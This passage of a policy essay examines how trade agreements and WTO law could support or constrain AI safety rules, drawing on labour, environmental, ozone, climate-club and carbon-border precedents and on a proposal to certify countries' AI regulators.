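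Clauses on forests have been more effective. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, by Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, used satellite images to measure deforestation after agreements took effect. Forest loss increased after agreements that had no provisions on forests or biodiversity, but such provisions offset the whole increase where they were included. The effect was concentrated in tropical developing countries.

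One plausible reason for the difference is that outsiders can see a cleared forest in satellite images, while a child working in a small workshop is easy to hide. If so, a clause about the size of data centres may be easier to enforce than one about the quality of safety tests. Another possible reason is that a government can protect a forest without reducing the income of the poorest families, although some farmers lose land they would have cleared.

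### An AI clause on trial

Suppose a trade agreement said, "No party shall weaken its frontier AI safety law to attract development." One party, Southland, requires outside safety tests before anyone releases a frontier model. It then exempts a developer that is deciding where to build its next laboratory, and another party, Northland, complains.

Northland must first show that Southland weakened a law. That is easy if Southland published the exemption. But Southland could get much the same result by cutting the testing agency's staff, and the clause does not cover enforcement. A country that never had an AI safety law could not break the clause. Governments might also hesitate to pass strict laws they could not later relax, which is a serious drawback when the first rules on a new technology will probably need correction.

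The words "to attract development" are harder to satisfy because they require intent. The Guatemala panel decided that the clause in its case had no such requirement. Southland can say that the test was badly designed and that the laboratory had nothing to do with the change. To prove otherwise, Northland would need evidence of why officials made the change. A minister's speech welcoming the laboratory might help, but officials who knew about the clause would be careful about what they said.

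If negotiators added "in a manner affecting trade", Northland would also need to prove a competitive advantage. It could easily show that the developer trades if the model is a chatbot sold worldwide, but would struggle if the developer used the model only for its own research. Such a model can still cause harm abroad, as the break-ins during company tests in 2026 showed.

The size of the advantage could be another obstacle. Suppose the tests cost $1 million and the model cost $1 billion to develop. A panel might consider a saving of 0.1 per cent too small to matter. Northland would do better to argue that skipping the tests saves time. If the tests take three months, the exempt developer can start selling three months before a competitor that has to complete them. A panel could infer an advantage from that, as one did for Avandia.

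Northland might therefore win, but on an argument that has little to do with its real concern, the harm the untested model could do to its people. If the clause covered only "sustained or recurring" failures, as CAFTA-DR does, a failure involving a single untested model would not breach it. That condition makes some sense for factories, where one unpunished dismissal rarely changes a whole industry, but a single frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

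The Korean case suggests that an AI agreement should commit governments to an international minimum standard without tying that commitment to trade. But the panel in that case could rely on decades of ILO decisions about union rights. Governments have no comparable body of decisions about what counts as an adequate safety test for a frontier model. They would have to write the tests into the treaty or choose an institution to set and update them.

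The burden of proof could also change. Under a presumption like the USMCA's, Southland would have to show that its exemption did not affect trade. The Guatemala panel reasoned similarly about a CAFTA-DR provision that excuses a failure resulting from a reasonable decision about how to use limited resources. It said that Guatemala would have to prove the excuse applied, since one government seldom knows how another makes such decisions. Southland would likewise know much more than Northland about why it cut the testing agency's staff.

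A version of the Rapid Response mechanism would let people complain about a single developer. Its employees or outside testers could petition a foreign government, much as Mexican workers do through their unions, though employees would need protection from dismissal. Deadlines would have to be short, because a ruling after nine years would be useless and even five months could be too long if the developer released the model in the meantime. An interim measure would therefore need to delay the release, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, whereas a factory can compensate a worker later with back pay.

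With these changes, the clause might read: "Each party shall require independent safety tests that meet the agreed standard before any developer deploys a frontier model, and shall not waive or fail to enforce this requirement, whether or not trade is affected." Northland could then win a case by showing that Southland had let one developer skip the tests. But governments would be much less willing to accept this clause than the original, which let each of them decide what its own law should require.

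## What trade law lets a country demand of foreign AI

A country that wants strict AI safety rules can write its own without waiting for a treaty, and apply them to every system sold in its market, including foreign ones. But WTO members have promised that their rules will not discriminate against foreign products or restrict trade more than necessary. How much a country may demand depends partly on whether its rule concerns the product itself or how it was made.

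### Products and processes

A product standard sets requirements for the finished product, such as how strong a bicycle frame must be. A process standard governs how producers make it. Some processes leave a trace in the product, as when apples carry less pesticide because farmers sprayed their orchards less. Other processes leave no trace. For example, a shirt sewn in a factory with unguarded machines looks like any other shirt.

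Rules about production methods that leave no trace in the product have fared worst in trade disputes. National treatment covers foreign products that are "like" domestic ones, and two identical shirts are alike even if they were made differently. In 1991 a GATT panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in nets that also killed dolphins, on the grounds that the fishing method did not affect tuna as a product. GATT members never adopted the ruling, but many environmentalists concluded from it that trade law forbade such rules altogether.

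AI rules can be product standards or process standards. A rule that chatbots must refuse to help with nerve agents is a product standard, and an inspector can test it on the finished system. A rule about training data is a process standard, but the process leaves a trace in the product because the data affect how the model behaves. A rule that developers must protect their computers from thieves is also a process standard, but it leaves no trace, because a badly guarded model gives the same answers as a well guarded one.

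Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, analysed complaints about digital products that governments raised in WTO committees. He did not try to separate processes that affect the product from those that do not, because the discussions made that distinction too hard to draw.

### The tests for goods

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies to mandatory rules about the characteristics of goods "or their related processes and production methods". Lawyers disagree about how far this includes processes that leave no trace in the product. A rule must not discriminate or be more trade-restrictive than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. Tribunals must consider the risks of not achieving that objective, which helps a government that is trying to prevent a catastrophe.

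Governments must also base their rules on international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. As Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) points out in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, the law presumes that a rule creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows an international standard and serves one of the objectives that the agreement lists, such as health, safety or national security.

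The GATT has its own list of general exceptions, which let a government keep a measure that breaks a GATT obligation if the measure passes two tests. First, it must serve a listed purpose, such as being "necessary" to protect health or public morals, or "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Second, the government must not apply it in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries or disguises a restriction on trade.

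**Shrimp and turtles.** The leading case on process standards began with a 1989 American law. Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles, but most turtles escape if the net has a turtle excluder device, a grid that guides them to an opening. The United States required its own trawlers to use the device and banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles comparably. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

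In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from dispute panels, accepted that turtles were an exhaustible natural resource and that the ban related to conserving them, even though the banned shrimp were no different from other shrimp. The turtles migrated through American waters, which the Appellate Body considered enough of a connection with the United States, so it did not decide whether a government could use the exception without one.

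The United States lost because of how it applied the ban. It effectively required other countries to copy the American programme, whatever the conditions in their own waters. It refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the trawler had used the device. It gave some countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt but the complainants only four months, and it negotiated seriously with some governments but not others. Countries denied certification had no hearing and no appeal.

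American officials kept the law but changed how they applied it. They could now certify a country whose programme differed from the American one if it protected turtles about as well. The United States also tried to negotiate a turtle agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States could not keep the ban until it had concluded an agreement. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate one were enough.

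A government could design an AI process standard in the same way, by accepting other countries' safety tests if they worked as well as its own, giving every developer the same time to prepare, and explaining its refusals. The first legal requirement would be harder to meet, however, because a safety rule would probably have to be "necessary" to protect health or public morals, while the turtle ban only had to "relate to" conservation. The connection with the importing country might be easier to show, since a model that helps criminals attack Northland's hospitals affects Northland more directly than a migrating turtle's death does.

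### Proof when the science is unsettled

A government that restricts a product because of a disputed risk may have to defend the quality of its evidence. The European Community had to do so when the United States and Canada challenged its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The case concerned six hormones and fell under a separate WTO agreement on food safety and on animal and plant diseases, which requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment.

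In 1998 the Appellate Body allowed governments to aim for more protection than international standards provided, to assess a risk without putting a number on it, and to rely on a minority of scientists if those scientists were qualified and respected. But the evidence had to be about the risk in question. The European studies showed that the hormones posed a general risk of cancer, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.

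One expert estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that perhaps one of those cases would come from eating treated beef. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because he had not studied the question himself. The Europeans therefore lost, although nobody had shown that the meat was safe.

The food agreement also lets a government act provisionally when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, as long as it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Europeans did not rely on this provision in 1998 because they regarded their ban as permanent.

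The food agreement does not apply to AI, and the TBT Agreement lacks that agreement's separate duty to assess risks and its provision for temporary measures. A tribunal would still consider the quality of the evidence when deciding whether a rule was necessary. In a 2001 case over a French asbestos ban, the Appellate Body confirmed that the GATT's health exception also allows governments to rely on a respected minority of scientists.

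Suppose Northland bans a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon. Exam results showing that language models know a lot about viruses would resemble the general studies of hormones. Northland would have better evidence if a trial showed that novices completed more of the dangerous steps with that model than without it. Without such a trial, Northland could more easily defend requiring tests before sale than a ban, because a testing requirement restricts trade less and could produce the missing evidence.

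### The EU AI Act as a trade measure

The EU AI Act is the obvious law on which to try these tests. It bans some uses of AI and allows others, which it classes as high-risk, only under conditions. According to Sekine's *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks throughout a system's life, check its training data, make human oversight possible and have the system assessed before they sell it. Importers must check that the foreign developer has done all this.

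A tribunal would first have to decide whether AI is a good or a service. Sekine says it can be either. A robot that contains AI is a good, while a chatbot used over the internet is a service. Car navigation is harder to classify, since a driver can buy it as a device or use the same software as an app. The classification matters because WTO members generally accepted broader obligations for goods than for services.

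The EU has not been entirely consistent on this. It has sided with governments that would apply the services rules even when a company could also sell the same thing as a good. But the Act treats AI systems much like products, with a safety mark like the one on toys, and in 2021 the EU notified the draft to the TBT Committee, which deals with goods. The EU's law against products linked to deforestation also concerns how producers make things, but the EU told the committee that it had not notified that law because it was outside the TBT Agreement, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss product safety in e-commerce, use of digital tools*.

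**If AI is a service**, it falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its obligations are weaker than those for goods, and the most important apply only to sectors that a government has agreed to open. In those sectors, a government may not limit the number of suppliers unless it reserved the right to do so. In a 2005 case brought by Antigua and Barbuda over American bans on internet gambling, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a limit of zero. A ban on one use of AI could fall under the same rule. Sekine thinks that requirements such as human oversight would count as technical standards, which in some circumstances must not be more burdensome than necessary.

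GATS also has general exceptions, which cover privacy and fraud as well as health and public morals. The measure must be "necessary" to achieve its aim, a requirement Sekine considers the biggest hurdle for the EU. Tribunals weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim.

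The EU AI Act bans using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. A foreign supplier could argue that telling employees about the system and asking for their consent would be enough. The EU could reply that employees who are afraid of losing their jobs cannot freely refuse. That seems a good answer, but the EU would need evidence that the ban protects employees better than disclosure and consent would. It would also have to enforce the ban equally against European and foreign suppliers. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its laws were necessary to protect public morals, but it lost because it could not show that they applied to American companies taking bets on horse races.

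*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) also examines the Act's bans and finds that they could conflict with both agreements, which is a much weaker finding than a breach. Lachmann notes that WTO tribunals have decided only a handful of cases about the digital economy, none since the Appellate Body stopped working at the end of the 2010s.

### What governments have said in Geneva

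Governments have discussed the Act mainly in the TBT Committee, where any member can raise a concern about another's rule, often while it is still a draft. China raised eight points there in March 2022. Among other things, it complained that the Act defined AI too broadly and asked the EU to drop a power that let regulators inspect a system's source code. American companies have long made similar complaints about China.

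According to da Fonseca Azevedo, the EU replied that it had based its definition of AI on the OECD's, and that a regulator would have to give reasons for wanting the source code. The final Act also requires the regulator to try other ways of checking the system first. China later raised the assessment procedures and the size of the fines.

China stopped asking for a new definition, but Lachmann does not think this shows that the discussion worked. The definition in the final Act was still broad, and the EU mostly explained its draft without inviting changes. Other complaints have gone on much longer and achieved even less. Between 2017 and November 2025, governments complained about China's Cybersecurity Law and its Encryption Law more than 25 times each.

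China, the EU and the United States dominate these discussions. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products in the TBT Committee up to the summer of 2025, and all but one involved at least one of the three. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns directed at the EU. Developing countries with small economies hardly took part, although many of them will use AI systems built under other countries' rules.

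Some recent disputes are more about who made a product than how it works. In June 2026 China criticised the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act in the WTO's services council, objecting that the EU wanted to identify countries of concern on the basis of "non-technical risks" (Kanth, *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). A developer excluded for its nationality cannot solve the problem by changing its model, as it could if the model had failed a test. A government that excludes suppliers by country would probably rely on the security exception, which lets members set trade obligations aside to protect essential security interests.

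### What trade agreements say about AI

Few trade agreements mention AI, and those that do require little. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, was the first to include a full article on it. The three governments recognised the value of ethical rules for AI and promised to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for its safe and responsible use. Sekine doubts how effective this is, since it does not oblige any government to regulate AI. By 2024, da Fonseca Azevedo had found five agreements with provisions specifically about AI, most of them meant to encourage cooperation.

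Larger counts include rules that affect AI without mentioning it. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examines 16 agreements involving 50 countries. Its "AI provisions" are rules on data, such as whether a company may send data abroad. It classifies each provision by how binding its wording is, from recognizing an issue to imposing an enforceable obligation. The table shows how many agreements cover each subject and how many of those contain an obligation.

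| Subject | Agreements that cover it | Agreements with an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data across borders | 16 | 10 |
| Protecting personal data | 12 | 9 |
| Where companies must keep their computers | 7 | 7 |
| Public access to government data | 4 | 4 |
| Domestic data infrastructure | 1 | 0 |

These numbers involve some judgement. Khorana and Mahate count the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement's clause on government data as an obligation, although it only requires governments to "endeavour". An obligation can also be weaker than it looks, as in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian agreement that restricts data localisation but lets each government decide whether its own policy makes an exception necessary. The table's five subjects do not include the safety of AI systems.

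**Do the provisions increase trade?** Sisto and van der Marel's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, published by the think tank ECIPE, uses a still broader definition. It counts 537 AI-related provisions in 137 agreements, about 60 per cent of them binding. They include rules on trade secrets and promises not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The paper measures an industry's dependence on AI by the share of European companies in that industry that used at least one AI technology in 2021.

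They estimated that binding provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade in AI-intensive industries, and non-binding ones with about 12 per cent more. The small difference suggests that cooperation on standards may help trade even if nobody can enforce it. But industries that use a lot of AI also tend to use other digital technology heavily, so the estimate may reflect digital trade in general. More trade in AI also does not mean that the AI is safer. The data on agreements end in 2022, before most companies had begun to sell generative AI.

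Bans on demanding source code are the clauses that could most directly obstruct safety regulation. Governments wrote them to stop other countries from making companies hand over valuable secrets in return for market access. The ban in the CPTPP, the Pacific agreement, protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The USMCA's ban goes further and also protects algorithms, but it has an exception for specific investigations. The agreement between the EU and Britain makes an exception for regulators who need code to protect the safety of users online.

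These exceptions suit a regulator who already suspects something, but a routine test of every frontier model before release might not count as a specific investigation under the USMCA. Safety testers also have little use for source code alone, since a model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. It is unclear whether weights count as source code or as an algorithm, because the negotiators had ordinary software in mind.

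The United States promoted these clauses for years, then withdrew its support in WTO talks in October 2023 to keep more freedom to regulate technology companies. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce that other participants in those talks published in July 2024 did not cover source code, the free flow of data or AI. Several participants, including the United States, Brazil and Indonesia, did not endorse it. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rules requires every member's consent, and India was among those that objected.

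Since 2025 the United States has returned to such promises in bilateral deals negotiated under the threat of higher American tariffs. In a deal signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. "Proprietary knowledge" could easily include a model's weights. Malaysia also agreed to consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers", but European officials insisted that the EU's digital laws were not part of the deal.

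### Floors or ceilings

A safety advocate could read these agreements as limits on how strictly governments can regulate AI. Their binding clauses mostly forbid governments from doing things like inspecting code without a good reason or requiring companies to keep data in the country. A government with no AI safety law would break none of these clauses. A government with a strict law might have to spend years defending it in a dispute, even if it eventually won, and a small country might choose a weaker law to avoid that.

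Privacy clauses support the opposite reading. Nine of the 16 agreements that Khorana and Mahate studied require governments to have a law that protects personal data. This minimum standard is low, since a CPTPP member can comply with a law that only enforces whatever privacy promises companies choose to make. But it shows that trade negotiators can set minimum standards when they want to. Khorana and Mahate also found that governments tend to copy clauses from one agreement to the next, so a good safety clause could spread the same way.

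International standards could raise the minimum requirements for foreign AI further. If governments agreed on a standard for testing frontier models, the TBT Agreement would protect any country that made the standard mandatory, and developers would have to meet it to sell there. A joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC had published 31 AI standards by August 2024, including one on how companies should manage their AI systems. Da Fonseca Azevedo notes that these are largely guidelines that leave countries a lot of discretion.

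A guideline may not qualify for that protection. When Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes, it said it was following guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. A WTO panel decided that the guidelines were not an international standard in the legal sense, although Australia won the case on other grounds. The TBT Agreement has no list of recognised standards bodies, so governments could promote rival AI standards in different organisations. China, for example, has more influence in the International Telecommunication Union than in bodies led by companies.

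For now, the first reading fits the texts better. The agreements contain many limits on what governments may demand of AI companies and almost no duties to demand anything. But the limits are fairly loose, as the turtle case shows, and are unlikely to stop a government that prepares its evidence and treats foreign developers fairly. The lack of duties is the more serious problem, because trade law does nothing about a country that chooses not to regulate.

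### Risks that arise before a sale

Importing countries can impose demanding requirements on companies that want to sell to them. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and to protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack. The security requirement is a process standard, and it applies to a data centre in Texas if the developer offers the model in Europe.

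But most of these duties depend on a sale or on use in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research for months before the EU has any say, and it may never sell the model.

A security rule can make theft less likely, but the importing country cannot control a stolen model at its border. The thief will not submit it for a safety assessment, and criminals can run the copy in a country without rules and attack Northland over the internet.

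Northland could refuse a developer's safe chatbot until the company also secured the models it keeps for internal use. That would resemble one of the mistakes in the first American shrimp ban to protect sea turtles, which kept out even shrimp caught without endangering turtles. Northland would have a better case than the United States did, because the company selling the chatbot would also be creating the danger. But the refusal would put no pressure on a developer that sells nothing to Northland, such as a military laboratory.

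## Market access as a reward for joining

A group of countries that reserves open trade for members of its agreement can put more pressure on a foreign government than a single importer can. Economists have studied this idea mainly for pollution, which, like an AI-enabled attack, crosses borders without passing through a market.

### Why countries stay out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten identical countries can each test AI models for dangerous abilities. Each unit of testing is worth $1 million a year to every country, wherever the testing happens. Testing gets more expensive as a country does more of it, with *a* units costing *a*²/2 million dollars. A country acting alone does one unit. If *m* countries form a group and count the benefits to one another, each does *m* units.

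The table shows what a member gains each year, in millions of dollars, if it stays in the group and if it leaves. If a member leaves, the others do only as much testing as suits a smaller group. The figures exclude testing by other outsiders, which is the same either way.

| Countries in the group | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
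| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten countries joined, each would gain $50 million, compared with $9.5 million with no group. But each would rather be the only one to stay out and benefit from the others' testing, which economists call free-riding. Nordhaus (2015) gets the same result for carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs*. In his simplest model, only groups of two or three countries are stable.

If the other nine countries punished one that left by doing less testing themselves, they would endanger themselves too. A trade penalty avoids this problem because trade is outside the agreement's subject. According to Nordhaus, the economist Scott Barrett reviewed environmental treaties and found very few that got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway. The ones that succeeded had a penalty from outside the treaty's subject.

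With such a penalty, a country joins if

C < T + B

where C is the cost of complying, minus any extra safety the country gets by joining. T is the trade it would lose by staying out, and B is the value of anything reserved for members, such as access to advanced chips. In the group of ten, C is $31.5 million, so each country stays if leaving would cost it more than that.

Real countries differ in size. Suppose Southland is a small country with no major AI developer, and complying would cost it $0.2 billion a year. Because it sells most of its exports to the group, it would lose $1 billion in trade by staying out, plus $0.1 billion in benefits. It joins, because the $0.2 billion cost is less than the $1.1 billion loss.

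Northland, a hypothetical large country with a leading AI industry, would lose $30 billion a year by joining because the group's rules would slow that industry down. Its companies sell mostly at home, so staying out would cost it only $12 billion in trade and $3 billion in membership benefits. That total of $15 billion is less than the cost of joining, so Northland stays out. If several of its best customers joined, its trade loss might rise to $28 billion. Staying out would then cost $31 billion, and Northland would join too. The same penalty can therefore fail in a small group and work in a large one. Northland is the hardest country to bring in, and its AI is also the most likely to harm the others.

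### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty with a penalty of this kind. Its members agreed to cut, and later to phase out, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to stop buying these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling the chemicals to those countries. Members also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs from non-members.

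A threat to stop trading is credible only if the countries making it would rather carry it out than back down. That is often doubtful, because they lose trade too. In Barrett's account, the ozone treaty's trade ban was credible because members had their own reasons to enforce it. Without the ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members would have lost the business without saving the ozone layer.

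The number of members also mattered. The treaty took effect only after countries with about two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so an outsider faced a ban by most of its potential trading partners. Rich members later set up a fund to help developing countries with their costs, and every country eventually joined. Substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be fairly cheap, which kept C low. A rule that slowed a leading AI industry would probably cost much more.

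The treaty also required its members to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The members decided a ban was not feasible.

### A climate club

Nordhaus asked whether a modest tariff could overcome free-riding on climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused emissions. The tariff would cover all imports because all of a non-member's emissions harm other countries, not just those from making its exports.

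His model divides the world into 15 regions. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent.

In one example, the carbon price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off (C in the joining condition), since it would spend $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions and avoid only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out (T). By joining, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariff on the countries still outside (B). The United States would therefore be $44.1 billion better off as a member.

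No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25, low tariffs brought in every region, and at $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all the possible benefits. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, because cutting emissions gets much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the trade penalty for a given tariff stays the same.

An AI agreement could run into the same problem. A modest tariff might persuade governments to require safety tests, which cost little compared with building a frontier model. A country that expects to lead the industry would be much less likely to accept a limit on training just to avoid the tariff.

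As the $36.7 billion also shows, most of the American reward for joining the club comes from using a tariff to make foreigners accept lower prices. This is awkward, because trade agreements exist to prevent that practice. The penalty is credible because members profit from it, but, as in the bicycle example, the gain disappears if outsiders respond with their own tariffs.

Nordhaus assumes that governments would amend trade law to allow the club's tariff and forbid retaliation, but a large country that had refused to join might well ignore the ban on retaliation. He warns that the club could endanger the open trading system and is worth having only if the benefits clearly justify the risk. He would also exempt the poorest countries. Bourany (2024) examines fairness in more detail, studying how to design such an agreement when it also redistributes income between countries.

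A more important difference for AI is that a single careless developer in a country outside the club could cause a catastrophe. Climate damage adds up across all emitters, so a club that includes most of them prevents most of the damage. Nordhaus did not model catastrophic thresholds, and he expected them to raise separate problems for designing a club.

### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has chosen a narrower measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which took full effect on 1 January 2026. It charges importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emit in making these goods. European producers of the same goods need emission permits, and the EU has given them many free permits to protect them from competitors with lower carbon costs. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026)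 explains that the EU created the charge to replace those free permits.

An importer will have to buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The price was €75.36 for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The importer owes less if the producer has already paid a carbon price abroad. If the exporting country charges €30 a tonne, for example, the importer owes about €45, leaving aside a reduction that reflects the free permits European producers still get. The exporting government keeps the €30, so it has a reason to tax carbon itself.

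Nordhaus doubts that such charges do much to bring countries into an agreement, because they affect only the emissions from goods that cross the border. American coal-fired power stations, for example, emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

CBAM's first year cannot settle the question, because importers have mostly dealt with paperwork and have not yet paid. More than 12,000 companies applied for authorisation in the first week of January, and iron and steel made up 98 per cent of the early volume, according to SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026). Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and importers must hand in the first ones by the end of that September. The penalty is €100 for each tonne they fail to cover.

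The EU's carbon border levy applies almost entirely to raw materials, so a foreign company can avoid it by making its steel into a simple product before shipping it. To close this loophole, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to add 417 such products from 2028 (Shah and Meijer, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*). This would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year (SteelOrbis, *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*).

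The deal also targets "resource shuffling", in which a producer sends its cleanest steel to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere. Europe's figures improve, but total emissions stay the same. An AI developer could do something similar by selling a well-tested model to strict countries and a more dangerous one to everybody else.

A border charge based on production costs would suit AI badly in any case. If a developer skipped safety tests, a charge equal to the money it saved would remove its unfair advantage in Northland's market, but would make people in Northland safer only if it led the developer to do the tests.

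### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose using market access to get governments to regulate AI development within their borders. An International AI Organization would work with national regulators and companies to set minimum standards for civilian frontier AI. It would then certify each country that had written the standards into law and could enforce them.

As one possible standard, they suggest three kinds of licence:

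- A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations. It would have to describe the training data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks.
- Companies that train such models would also need a licence, which would depend partly on their security and their past compliance.
- Large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report who was training frontier models.

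Certifying countries instead of companies is meant to protect secrets. An international inspector at a leading laboratory could learn its methods, and governments with frontier developers fear that rivals would obtain them. Under the proposal, each country's regulator would inspect its domestic companies. National regulators could also act faster than an international body that had to refer violations to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. But the international organisation would have to judge how well a regulator supervised a laboratory without seeing inside the laboratory.

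Countries that cannot afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, but their own governments would still impose any penalties.

Under the proposal, members would ban imports of AI products unless every country in the supply chain had a certificate. The ban could cover a wide range of products, because members would require that "any AI involved in product development" come from a certified country. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips and AI models to uncertified countries.

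Each member might be tempted to leave these costly bans to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. They acknowledge that this stricter version would be harder for governments to launch, and that if one important market left, others could drop the requirement too.

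### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The proposal combines features of three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. The US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether a country meets the international standards. If the country falls short, the regulator can bar its airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related rules.

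Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that do not comply. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, uses a list of 11 outcomes to check whether a country's laws produce results. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

Trager and colleagues cite figures to show that these systems work. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. However, better engineering would have made aircraft much safer even without the audits. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The compliance figure is more useful for AI because it shows that governments will change their laws under this sort of pressure. It does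 not show that money laundering has fallen, which, as they note, is hard to measure.

Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials know which country's regulator is responsible for it. The great powers largely agree about aviation safety, but Trager and colleagues expect them to disagree about AI. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the new organisation should belong to the United Nations or be independent.

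### Would the bans be legal?

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that trade law would probably allow the bans. They cite the exceptions for health, safety and security, and the TBT Agreement's support for international standards, which the new organisation could supply. They also expect a tribunal to accept the bans as necessary if the bans reduce the risks effectively, because so much is at stake.

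The turtle case suggests a problem with certifying countries. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would exclude a careful developer whose government had weak rules, much as the first American ban excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with the required device. Members could exempt such a developer if it accepted direct inspection. That would make the ban easier to defend but reduce the pressure on the developer's government.

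### Tracing AI through a supply chain

The EU needs an elaborate system to find out how a foreign mill made its steel, even though steel is a physical material. National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes rules that require emissions data from each plant and an inspector's visit at least every two years. Where data are missing, officials can use a standard figure for the country of origin.

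AI is harder to trace. Customs officers could ask which model runs a car's driving system, but engineers may also have used a chatbot to design the brakes, and the finished car would not show which one. A standard figure would not help, because the rule is a ban and someone has to decide whether the car may enter.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that existing export controls would have to evolve. They point to certified timber, which auditors follow through every company that handles it, and to techniques for marking digital files so that people can check who owns them and whether anyone has altered them. A mark could prove that a model came from a certified developer, but not that nobody had used an uncertified model along the way.

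The ban would therefore work best for AI models themselves and for products that run them, much as the ozone treaty covered refrigerators that contained CFCs but not electronics cleaned with them. A country that stayed out could no longer sell its chatbots to members, but it could still sell them cars and medicines designed with the same models. This weakens the penalty, so T in the joining condition would be much smaller than the proposal suggests.

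### Losing the best models

A ban also hurts the countries that impose it, whereas members of the climate club profit from their tariff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that members of an AI agreement pay Northland's developers $50 billion a year for AI services that are worth $80 billion to them. If Northland's developers make a $20 billion profit on these sales, a ban costs Northland $20 billion and the members $30 billion, so Northland would have good reason to expect the members to give in.

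Trager and colleagues avoid much of this problem by assuming that the leading AI countries regulate their own developers first and then help found the system. In that case, members keep the best models and outsiders lose access to them. This was a reasonable hope in 2023, but the United States has since withdrawn much of its federal AI safety policy. Requiring members to enforce the ban would help against a small outsider, but it could lead members to leave if the outsider supplied the best models.

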